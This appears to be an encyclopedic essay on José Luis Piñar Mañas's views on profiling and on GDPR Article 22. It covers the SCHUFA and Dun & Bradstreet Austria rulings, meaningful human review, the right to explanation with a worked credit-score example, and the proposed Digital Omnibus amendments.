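# José Luis Piñar Mañas on automated decisions and profiling under the GDPR

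## Who Piñar Mañas is and what the writings cover

José Luis Piñar Mañas is a Spanish professor of administrative law who directed Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), from 2002 to 2007. He has written for more than twenty years on data protection and how digital technology affects privacy. Part of that work concerns profiling and the algorithms that sort people by their data and help decide what each person can see, buy or borrow. The main law in this field is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive. It has applied since 25 May 2018.

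A few terms recur throughout, and a bank that lends money can illustrate them. A controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The bank is a controller when it chooses to check applicants' account histories before lending. A data subject is the person the data are about, such as a woman applying for a mortgage. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as income, health or tastes. The bank profiles the applicant when its software estimates from her spending how likely she is to repay. Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its decision rules by hand. The bank might fit a program to thousands of old loans and their outcomes to find the patterns that went with default. Profiling can also be done without machine learning, for example by a computer that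 adds up points from a simple table.

### Career

Piñar Mañas earned his doctorate at Madrid's Complutense University in 1986, as a pupil of the administrative lawyer Eduardo García de Enterría, and later held chairs at the University of Castilla-La Mancha and at CEU San Pablo, a private university in Madrid. According to ITEI's *1er Congreso Internacional de Transparencia 2012* (2012), his speaker's biography for a conference in Mexico, he ran the AEPD from November 2002 to February 2007 and was vice-president of the Article 29 Working Party from 2004 to 2007. The Working Party brought Europe's national data protection authorities together to advise on the 1995 Directive. The European Data Protection Board has since replaced it.

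He has also helped to write law. According to ITEI, he chaired the joint committee of the Ministry of Justice and the AEPD that drafted the 2007 implementing regulation for Spain's 1999 data protection act. He later became president of the public-law section of the General Codification Commission, a body of jurists that prepares legislation for the Ministry of Justice. In 2016, Piñar Mañas reported in *Hacia un nuevo modelo europeo de protección de datos* that the section and the AEPD were analysing what the GDPR would mean for the 1999 act, and added that the act would need amending. The section was therefore involved at the start of the reform, but the evidence does not show that the section, or Piñar Mañas himself, drafted the data protection act that Spain passed in December 2018 to fit the GDPR.

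In June 2012 Universidad CEU San Pablo launched a chair on privacy, society and innovation with Google's backing, and Piñar Mañas became its holder. In the university's *Memoria 2012-2017*, the rector calls it the first chair of its kind that Google created in Europe. Google's policy director for Spain and Portugal sat on the chair's five-member monitoring committee. Piñar Mañas was also a member of the council that advised Google on the right to be forgotten.

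Piñar Mañas (2018), *Derecho e innovación tecnológica. Retos de presente y futuro*, is a lecture he gave as holder of the Google chair. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of which depends on profiles of users. He still criticised the practice, using behavioural advertising as his main example of how profiling can shape a person's identity from outside.

### The texts

Two of the relevant texts are ceremonial lectures rather than legal commentary. Piñar Mañas gave *¿Existe la privacidad?* ("Does privacy exist?") to open the academic year in 2008. He began with a 1999 remark by Scott McNealy, the head of Sun Microsystems, that people already have no privacy and should get over it, then asked what privacy is, what threatens it and whether the law can defend it. The printed version is a learned essay with more than 130 footnotes. It came eight years before the GDPR, so the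 law it discusses is the 1995 Directive and the Spanish act of 1999.

The 2018 lecture is shorter, at about twenty pages, and broader, ranging from the invention of the telephone to a proposed right not to be digital. Piñar Mañas delivered it on 8 February, the feast day of the law faculty's patron saint, fifteen weeks before the GDPR began to apply. One section of the lecture covers algorithms and identity. The only GDPR article he quotes is Article 24, on the controller's responsibility.

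"Sociedad, innovación y privacidad" appeared in 2017, between the two lectures, in a special issue of the journal *Información Comercial Española* on digital change in the economy. Piñar Mañas explains in a footnote to the later lecture that some of its reflections on disruptive technology come from this article, so where the two texts coincide, they count as a single statement of his view.

The 2016 volume, *Reglamento General de Protección de Datos. Hacia un nuevo modelo europeo de privacidad*, is a collective commentary of 38 chapters and more than 900 pages, with an annex that sets the GDPR beside the old Directive. Piñar Mañas directed it and wrote the introduction, the chapter on the regulation's purpose and the chapter on sending data outside the EU.

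María Álvarez Caro, one of the volume's two coordinators, wrote the chapter on automated decisions, not Piñar Mañas. Her chapter, XIV, also covers the rights to rectification, erasure, restriction and objection, and discusses automated decisions under their own heading on pages 241 and 242. Juan Antonio Hernández Corchete wrote the chapter on transparency, which includes the duty to tell people that profiling is taking place. Citing the book as "Piñar Mañas (2016)" for a reading of either topic therefore credits the wrong person.

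Piñar Mañas's own introduction and the 2008 and 2018 lectures do not discuss Article 22, the GDPR's rule on decisions without meaningful human involvement. He lists the regulation's important novelties at some length, from the right to be forgotten to the size of the fines, but omits Article 22 without giving a reason. One possible explanation is that the rule was not really new, since the 1995 Directive already contained a provision on automated individual decisions.

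He has continued to publish. His article "¿Quo vadis, protección de datos?" ("Where are you going, data protection?") appeared in issue 36 of Revista de Privacidad y Derecho Digital (2025).

### A right of its own

Piñar Mañas contributes to the debate on profiling more by explaining the right behind particular clauses than by interpreting the clauses themselves. His fullest account of that right, set out in 2008, starts from the idea of control.

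The older American formula for privacy was the right to be let alone, a phrase that the judge Thomas Cooley coined in 1888 and Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis made famous two years later. Piñar Mañas considers it still valuable but superseded. He prefers Alan Westin's definition in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which is a person's freedom to choose what to communicate, when and to whom. On this view, a person who shares information keeps her privacy until she loses control of that information.

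Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned this idea into a constitutional right, informational self-determination, in its 1983 census judgment. Piñar Mañas recounts the court's reasoning that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan and decide. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a meeting, for example, will probably stay at home. The court added that automated processing can make an otherwise unimportant detail significant, so no personal data are trivial any more. This matters for profiling, which combines details that reveal little on their own.

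On Piñar Mañas's account, data protection became a separate fundamental right in 2000. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights of that year protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 8, anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People have a right to see their data and have them corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. On 30 November 2000, the Spanish Constitutional Court reached a similar result in its judgments 290 and 292. In judgment 292, the court described the right as a power of disposal and control that lets people decide which data to hand over, know who holds them and for what purpose, and object.

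The separate right to data protection mainly adds wider coverage. Spanish constitutional law also protects *intimidad*, the reserved sphere of personal and family life, which Piñar Mañas treats as narrower than privacy. A postcode and a shopping list hardly belong to that sphere, but data protection covers them. In a footnote, he quotes the Constitutional Court's explanation that the right extends to any data that identify a person, intimate or not, even data open to the public, because others could use them to draw up an ideological, racial, sexual or economic profile. The court was therefore already considering profiling when it defined the right, sixteen years before the GDPR.

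Piñar Mañas does not always distinguish clearly between the two rights. In 2008 he insisted that privacy, intimacy and data protection are not equivalent, but also that privacy cannot exist unless data protection works. Ten years later he wrote of the person's "right to privacy or data protection" as if the terms were interchangeable. This does little harm in a lecture to a general audience, but the 2008 text is the better guide for deciding which right a particular algorithm might infringe.

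Piñar Mañas also acknowledges a difficulty with resting everything on control. Most intrusions go unnoticed, people can rarely get their data back once third parties have them, and an individual can do very little against technology that gathers information invisibly. He also cites scholars who doubt that statutes help much. Colin Bennett and Charles Raab think privacy laws have at most a marginal effect on the growth of surveillance, and James Rule thinks they often serve to legitimise new systems of it. Piñar Mañas concedes that there is some truth in this. He still wants fundamental rights to rest on legislation, but supplemented by self-regulation, stronger independent authorities, an assessment of new technology's effect on privacy before it comes into use, and "privacy by design", which means building safeguards into a system from the start.

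### From managing data to using information responsibly

The GDPR adopted all of those additions in some form, which helps to explain how Piñar Mañas read it in 2016. In his introduction to the volume, he mainly argues that the regulation brings a new model, shifting from the management of data to the responsible use of information.

In reply to others who had called the GDPR a Copernican turn, Piñar Mañas says that most of the Directive's principles, perhaps all of them, remain at the base of the system, and that the essential content of the right to data protection is largely unchanged. The GDPR does change what a controller has to do. Under the old Spanish regime, an organisation could follow a fixed list of tasks: register its files, adopt a security document, put the security measures in place and write the information notices. In his view, this formal compliance was never really enough,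 and the GDPR should end the idea that it is. Controllers now have to make their own decisions, based on the processing they carry out and the nature of the data.

Before the GDPR, the bank would have registered its file of loan applicants and printed a privacy notice on the form. Now it has nothing to register, but before it uses a new scoring program it has to consider what harm the program might do to applicants, choose safeguards to match, and keep evidence that it did both. Piñar Mañas attributes this change to a combination of provisions, including accountability (the duty to comply and to be able to prove it), data protection by design and by default, the data protection officer, the internal record of processing, and the impact assessment required before any processing likely to carry a high risk.

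Piñar Mañas accepts that these elements move Europe closer to the American model, which relies on self-regulation. They do not amount to deregulation because, as he observes, European legislators also strengthened the independent authorities and the penalties. Fines can now reach 20 million euros or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Antonio Troncoso Reigada built the volume's chapter on supervisory authorities around much the same contrast, between Anglo-American accountability and the continental model of strong authorities.

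The claim is persuasive as an account of who now does the work of compliance, but it was also a forecast. Piñar Mañas wrote two years before the GDPR applied, and he supports the claim with the text of the regulation, not with evidence of how any controller behaved. The claim is also a little hard to reconcile with the 2008 account, in which the right consisted in a person's own control over their data. The new model leaves much of the judgement to the controller, whom the right is supposed to restrain. This may be more realistic for profiling, since a bank can inspect a scoring program and an applicant cannot. But it works only if the bank inspects the program honestly and an authority is able to check.

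Piñar Mañas did not think the new model was simpler than the old one, because although its rules are more uniform across the Union, they leave more to controllers' own assessment. He worried that large companies and public administrations would cope with this much better than small businesses and minor public bodies. For example, a small lender that buys its scoring program from a supplier has to make the same kind of judgement about it as a large bank does, but may have nobody on staff who can.

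## Profiling, personal identity and the limits of Article 22

In section 5 of the 2018 lecture, Piñar Mañas says he thinks algorithms can harm people by gradually shaping who they become. This harm is easier to miss than the errors, leaks and unfair refusals that a controller will probably think of first, because the people who suffer it are mostly content. Article 22 of the GDPR deals instead with single important decisions that a machine takes alone, such as the refusal of a loan.

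### An identity shaped from outside

Piñar Mañas starts from the expectation that people will increasingly have an online identity alongside their physical one. Others can define that online identity without the person's own choice playing much part. His argument has five steps:

1. Algorithms track what people do online and infer their tastes and priorities.
2. People then see the products and content that fit those tastes.
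3. They find this comfortable and have little reason to object, and the process is hard to notice anyway.
4. They come across fewer things that are new or different, and become less open to them.
5. In the long run, outsiders condition or even define their personality, and they become easier to control.

He concludes that this calls into question the right to the free development of one's personality, meaning a person's freedom to work out for herself what sort of person to be. He cites no constitutional text for it, but the idea is well established in both legal traditions he draws on. Spain's constitution names it among the foundations of political order, and Germany's Constitutional Court relied on it in the 1983 census judgment.

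His example is online behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements by tracking what people do on the internet. A man who books two walking holidays might start to see advertisements for boots, tents and mountain huts, and like them. Advertisements for a jazz festival or an Italian course, which he might also have liked, would go to other people.

Piñar Mañas says that this advertising will close off access to other products, or at least will not make access easier. The second, weaker claim is close to true by design, since a screen has limited room and a familiar product takes the place of an unfamiliar one. But the man can still look up the jazz festival, so the weaker claim alone hardly shows that anyone has shaped his identity. The stronger claim would show more, but it needs evidence, and he gives none in the lecture.

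Families, newspapers and shopkeepers have always steered people's tastes too, often narrowly. A village shop in 1950 stocked far less than websites now recommend. The argument therefore works only if the algorithm is worse than whatever would otherwise have steered people, or different in kind. The most plausible difference in kind is that each person gets a separate selection and can't easily tell what it leaves out.

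Even so, the identity argument adds to Piñar Mañas's 2008 account of privacy as control. Someone who willingly accepts personalised advertising has arguably kept control of her data, but the argument explains how she might still be worse off.

### Do recommendations narrow what people see?

The best evidence on the fourth step comes from recommendation systems, which work much as behavioural advertising does. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues measured how varied each user's listening was by how similar the songs were to one another. Listening that came from recommendations was less varied than listening users chose for themselves. Users whose listening became more varied over time had usually moved away from recommendations.

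That fits the narrowing claim, but it is a correlation. People may turn to recommendations when they want something familiar, so the narrowness may come partly from their own choices. The same researchers found that users with varied tastes were more likely to buy a subscription and to stay. A streaming company therefore has a commercial reason to broaden its users' tastes, which Piñar Mañas does not consider.

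The fifth step, from narrower exposure to a changed person, looks weaker. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, giving some people politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slant had only limited effects on participants' views about policy. But these were short experiments on political opinion, and Piñar Mañas has in mind a slow change in music, leisure, travel and shopping habits. His claim about narrower exposure has some support, while his claim about identity remains a plausible conjecture that nobody has tested over the years such a change would take.

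### What Article 22 covers

Near the end of the lecture, Piñar Mañas asks how the law will define the framework for decisions in legal relations once artificial intelligence is involved, and what liability rules it will need. He leaves both questions open, though Article 22 was already a partial answer to the first.

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects on her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has one of these effects.

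Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, so profiling alone is not enough. A bank that calculates a customer's credit score but never uses it has profiled her without making a decision about her.

Article 22 applies only to decisions produced by automated processing alone. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the article does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

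The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or denying a social benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

A controller may still take such a decision in three situations:

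- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must itself provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person can have a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision. The controller's separate duty to explain the logic of the decision comes from other articles.

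The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Even within the three exceptions, a controller may base the decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must protect the person's interests in either case. This affects profiling because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2022 that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly also count as sensitive. A lending program that detects regular payments to a cancer clinic may therefore be using health data, even if nobody entered a diagnosis.

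### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about what "the right not to be subject to" such a decision meant. On one reading it is a right to object, so the bank may let its software decide and has to stop only if the applicant objects. The wording and the article's place in the chapter on individual rights support this reading, and the legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended it at length in 2021.

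If Article 22 is instead read as a prohibition, the bank breaks the law from the first automated refusal unless an exception applies. The exceptions support this reading, since it would be odd to require explicit consent for something that is lawful until the person objects. This reading also protects the many applicants who never learn that the decision was automated and so would not think to object.

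The CJEU settled the matter in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judges read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it. That reading suits Piñar Mañas's account of people who do not resist, because it protects them even if they notice nothing.

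### A loan refused on a score

The same judgment greatly widened the meaning of "decision", as an invented example helps to show. A credit agency uses a woman's payment history to give her a score of 540 out of 1,000. She applies to a bank that refuses loans to anyone below 600. The bank's software compares the two numbers and sends her a refusal.

The bank has clearly taken a solely automated decision with a significant effect. It is harder to say whether the agency has too, because it neither granted nor refused the loan. The agency could argue that it only supplies a number and that its customers decide what to do with it.

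SCHUFA made essentially that argument. The law firm TLT reports in *SCHUFA case* that a German bank had refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, because of a score from SCHUFA. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 then binds the agency as well as the lender.

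The judges were mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency that did the real evaluating. It would apply to the bank, but the bank would often be unable to explain how the agency had produced the score.

Suppose the bank in the invented case rejects 990 of every 1,000 applicants who score below 600. The bank draws strongly on the score, so the agency made a decision within Article 22 when it gave the woman a score of 540. Suppose she then goes to a second bank, where a loan officer looks at her salary, savings and rent, and 300 of every 1,000 applicants who score below 600 get their loan. In that case, the agency can argue with some force that its score was one piece of evidence among several. The CJEU set no percentage, but relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost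 every case.

This is awkward because the agency did exactly the same calculation both times, yet its legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know. It could ask them, or limit that use by contract. I still think this is better than the alternative, in which the most influential party to the decision has the fewest duties.

The agency also needs its own exception. It has no contract with the applicant, though it might rely on the loan contract she wants with the bank. Her consent is doubtful if she can't get a loan without it. The remaining exception is national law, but in OQ's case the German court doubted that Germany's provision on scoring was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that court to decide.

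### Meaningful human involvement

The second bank's loan officer takes the decision outside Article 22 only if she really makes it. The Article 29 Working Party finalised guidelines on this on 6 February 2018, two days before Piñar Mañas gave his lecture. Under these guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

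An officer who sees only "540: refuse" and clicks to confirm does not meet that standard. An officer who has the full file but must clear 200 applications in an eight-hour day probably does not meet it either, because she has less than two and a half minutes for each. Checking how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendations can help show whether the review is real. If they never do, it is more likely that nobody is reviewing the recommendations than that the software is excellent.

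Courts have examined companies' claims that humans reviewed their decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and so treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

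Human involvement before a decision also differs from the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees afterwards. If a loan officer weighs the file before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If software has already refused the loan lawfully under an exception, the applicant can ask for a person to review the refusal. Most applicants will not ask, so human involvement beforehand affects many more people.

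### Why advertising usually escapes

The man who sees advertisements for walking boots has been profiled much as the loan applicant has, and no human chose his advertisements. But they do not seriously affect him, since he loses no right or loan and can ignore them. For this reason, the Working Party considered that targeted advertising typically falls outside Article 22.

It allowed for exceptions, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects, how the advertisement reaches them and whether the advertiser exploits a known weakness. One of its examples is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and may fall further into debt. The woman with the score of 540 could easily be in that position.

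The main example in Piñar Mañas's identity argument usually falls outside Article 22, the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions. Article 22 covers individual decisions, while the harm he describes builds up over thousands of trivial selections. One could try to treat all these selections as a single decision. The Working Party did accept that a lasting impact on someone's behaviour or choices can count as significant, which is very nearly what he alleges. But a court would want evidence of the impact on a particular person, and the studies so far do not provide it. The SCHUFA ruling does not help much, because the claimant in that case, OQ, could point to a refused loan.

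Other rules come closer. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the controller must then stop. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. But both rules depend on the user acting, and on Piñar Mañas's account a comfortable user won't. The consent exception in Article 22 has the same weakness. If he is right, the remedy has to lie in how companies design their systems, with limits that apply even to users who are happy with what they get.

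### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The draft replaces the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of situations in which a controller may take one. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

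The change of form may matter less than they fear, because a rule that permits automated decisions only in three situations still forbids them in all others. The change to the contract exception is more substantial. At present the bank has to show that an automated decision is necessary for the loan contract, and an applicant can reply that a loan officer could have decided just as well. Under the Commission's draft that reply would fail, because the bank could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

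Member states resisted the new structure. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, where governments negotiate, that appeared to drop it. The Council presidency circulated a second compromise in April 2026. According to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), this text keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. It moves the Commission's point about contracts into a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation. Under the recital, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it.

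A letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the second compromise hardly differed from the current Article 22 and so failed to make fully automated decisions fit for the future. That fairly describes the article but underrates the recital. A bank would cite it to defend automated refusals, though a court would give it less weight than a binding provision.

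The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the April wording survived. In *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. Parliament expects to reach its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Until they agree on a text, the present Article 22 continues to apply, along with the CJEU's reading of it as a prohibition.

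## What people must be told about an algorithm's logic

When a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, she can contest the decision under Article 22, but that right is of little use unless she knows the reasons for it. Other articles of the GDPR require controllers to disclose something about how their algorithms work. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this includes the reasons for a particular decision, until the CJEU largely answered the question in February 2025.

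### Transparency in Piñar Mañas's writings

Piñar Mañas does not discuss a right to explanation in either lecture or in his introduction to the 2016 volume. His list of the GDPR's novelties leaves out Articles 13 to 15, which contain the duties to inform. In the introduction, he mentions information notices only as one of the formal tasks that are no longer enough. Hernández Corchete, in a chapter of the same volume, gives the duty to inform much more weight, treating it as a principal element of the fundamental right to data protection.

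The 2018 lecture places a duty to give reasons on public authorities. Piñar Mañas observes that flexible rules give supervisors and judges more discretion, and that they must therefore justify their decisions more fully, especially when they impose penalties. He does not extend the point to companies, but it carries over fairly well, since a bank that scores applicants with a program of its own choosing also has wide discretion over people who can't see how it uses that discretion. His 2008 account of data protection as control also suggests that companies should give reasons, though he does not draw that conclusion there either.

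He did have a part in one text that calls for explanations, the Spanish government's charter of digital rights. In June 2020 ESMARTCITY (2020) listed him among the experts the government had appointed to advise on it. The Gobierno de España's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021) calls for artificial intelligence to be explainable and for people to be able to challenge automated decisions. It says public bodies should give reasons for their digital decisions in natural language, covering the legal rules, the technology and the criteria they applied, and that officials should explain any departure from an automated system's proposal.

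The charter is not binding, and the government added in a footnote that the experts did not necessarily agree with every proposal in it. The charter is therefore weak evidence of what Piñar Mañas himself thinks about explanations.

### Notice, access and explanation

Articles 13 and 14 require notice in advance. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person herself must inform her at that moment. Article 14 covers data obtained from elsewhere, as when a credit agency gets payment records from a telephone company, and normally allows up to a month. Under both articles, a controller that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must disclose that it does so, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and expected consequences for the person.

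Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to the same information on request. She can ask at any time, including after a decision, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

The GDPR expressly mentions an explanation of a single decision only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. The recital lists it among the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, along with human intervention and the chance to contest the result. Article 22 includes the other safeguards but not the explanation, and a recital does not create a right on its own.

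The Article 29 Working Party said in its 2018 guidelines that controllers should explain in their notices, in simple terms, the rationale behind their decisions or the criteria they use, but need not publish the full algorithm. A lender, for example, could say that it considers the details on the application form, the applicant's past arrears and public records such as insolvencies, and explain why each is relevant.

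Spain lets controllers deliver the notice in layers. Under Article 11 of the 2018 act, when a controller collects data directly from a person, the first layer must identify the controller, state the purpose of the processing, mention the person's rights, and provide a link or another easy and immediate way to reach the rest. If the controller will use the data for profiling, the first layer must also disclose this and inform the person of her right to object to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, where Article 22 of the GDPR gives her that right. The controller can leave the algorithm's logic to the second layer, which many applicants will never open.

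The Spanish act's wording is slightly unfortunate because it refers to a right to *object* to automated decisions, whereas the CJEU has since read Article 22 as a prohibition. A bank that copies this wording into its notice could leave an applicant thinking that its software is always allowed to decide unless she objects.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In a 2017 article in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR required only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision. A general explanation might cover the kinds of data a scoring program uses and the weight it gives them.

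They relied partly on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted Article 22 to include an explanation of the decision, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. They also pointed out that a notice under Article 13 or 14 usually comes before any decision exists, so it can only describe the system in general. They thought Article 15 should have the same meaning because it uses the same words, including the reference to "envisaged" consequences.

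Brkan, in *Inteligencia artificial, aprendizaje automático, algoritmos y protección de datos*, traces the duty to inform back to the Commission's 2012 draft, where it was part of the article on profiling. Legislators later moved it to Articles 13 and 14, among the general duties to inform. They therefore kept the duty to tell people about automated decisions, but placed it further from the right to contest those decisions.

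Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in reply later in 2017, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It should at least enable her to exercise her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one could separate the system from the decision so neatly. Someone who knows exactly how a program turns data into a score, and knows her own data, can work out why she got her score.

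Some Spanish scholars also accepted that a right to explanation existed. Hernández (2020), in *Decisiones algorítmicas de perfilado*, counted it among the rights specific to profiling decisions, along with the right to human intervention.

Wachter and her colleagues were right that the legislators chose not to write a right to an explanation into Article 22. But their reading of Article 15 was weaker, because a person can request access after the decision, when there is a particular result to explain. Under their reading, a person could also contest a decision but might never learn the reasons for it.

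### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case that settled most of this question began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed CK's credit as insufficient. CK asked the agency for the logic behind the assessment. An Austrian court held that the agency had not given enough information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought it had. CK appealed, and Vienna's administrative court asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

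In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The judges called this a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Much like Selbst and Powles, they reasoned that a person who cannot understand a decision cannot effectively contest it. Because they found the right in Article 15 itself, it no longer matters much that recital 71 is not binding.

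The agency must give the person concerned a concise and intelligible explanation, however complicated its model is. Handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but they left it to the national court to decide whether that would be enough in CK's case.

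Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not mean refusing all information. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If the agency thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see.

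The ruling concerns what a controller owes someone who asks, so an applicant who never asks may still receive only the general notice. It is also limited to decisions that fall within Article 22, so if a loan officer has genuinely assessed the application, the applicant cannot rely on the ruling to demand the reasons.

### A notice, a formula and a usable explanation

The bank refused the woman with the score of 540 because it requires 600. Suppose its notice said that it uses a credit score based on payment history, use of existing credit and stability of address. This would help her before she applies by telling her which records to check. But an applicant who gets the loan receives the same notice, so it cannot explain why the bank refused her.

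Now suppose that the credit agency sends her its formula:

*Score = 700 − 40 × missed payments − 2 × percentage points of credit use above 30 + 5 × years at current address*

The agency's records show three missed payments, credit use at 60% of her limit and four years at her address. She loses 120 points, then 60, gains 20, and ends up with 540. A patient applicant could check this. The CJEU ruled out *complex* formulas as explanations, and an agency might argue that one this simple is clear enough, but many people would struggle with it, and real formulas are usually longer.

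A usable explanation might instead read: "If you had been using 30% of your credit limit rather than 60%, your score would have been 600 and the bank would not have refused you on the basis of your score." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a change in the facts that would have altered the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in a paper first circulated in 2017, and the CJEU later suggested this kind of explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt were among the scholars who had denied that the GDPR gave a right to explanation.

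However, a counterfactual can leave out important information. Suppose one of the three missed payments is a mistake in the agency's records. Correcting it would raise her score to 580, which is still too low, so an explanation that looks for a single sufficient change would not mention it. But with the mistake corrected, she would only need to reduce her credit use to 50%, not 30%. A good explanation should therefore give a change that would have been enough and also list the main data behind the score, which here include the three missed payments.

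The explanation also needs information from both the agency, which knows how it calculated 540, and the bank, which chose the cut-off of 600. If the agency does not know the cut-off, it can tell her how to raise her score but not by how much.

### Why machine learning makes this harder

In the formula above, a missed payment always lowers the score by 40 points, but in a machine-learning model the effect may not be fixed. Suppose the agency replaces the formula with a program that combines 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests fitted to old loans. Reducing credit use to 30% might now add 60 points for someone with a long record at one employer, but only 5 for someone who has just changed jobs. The agency can describe the model in general, but that will not tell this applicant which change would have helped her. Selbst and Powles argue that someone who knows the system and her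 own data can work out the decision, which is true here in principle but of little use to her.

The agency can still find counterfactuals by changing her data and running the program again. If the model uses 40 items of data, there are 780 ways to choose two of them, and ten alternative values for each item make 78,000 combinations, which a computer can test quickly. It is harder to decide which of the successful combinations to tell her about.

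Some would be useless, such as having lived at her address for ten more years. Others might be impossible in combination, such as a higher income and fewer hours at the same hourly wage. Dozens of realistic ones may remain, and she couldn't easily tell if an agency that wants to avoid complaints chose the one that makes its model look most reasonable.

A counterfactual also describes the model as it was when it scored her. If the agency refits the model three months later, she may cut her credit use to 30% as suggested and still be refused. The explanation would have been accurate about the old decision but misleading as advice, so the agency should make clear whether it is explaining that decision or advising her on how to get approved in future.

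Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle to this kind of explanation, because one applicant's counterfactual reveals little about a large model. A competitor could learn much more by collecting thousands of them, so it makes sense to watch for bulk requests, but that risk hardly justifies refusing a single applicant.

### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

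The main difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 can apply even when a human took part in the decision, as when a loan officer bases her refusal partly on an AI system's score. The duty falls on the bank that uses the system, not on the agency that supplies the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and only to AI systems. A simple points table that people wrote by hand would probably not count as an AI system, although the GDPR covers it like any other automated scoring.

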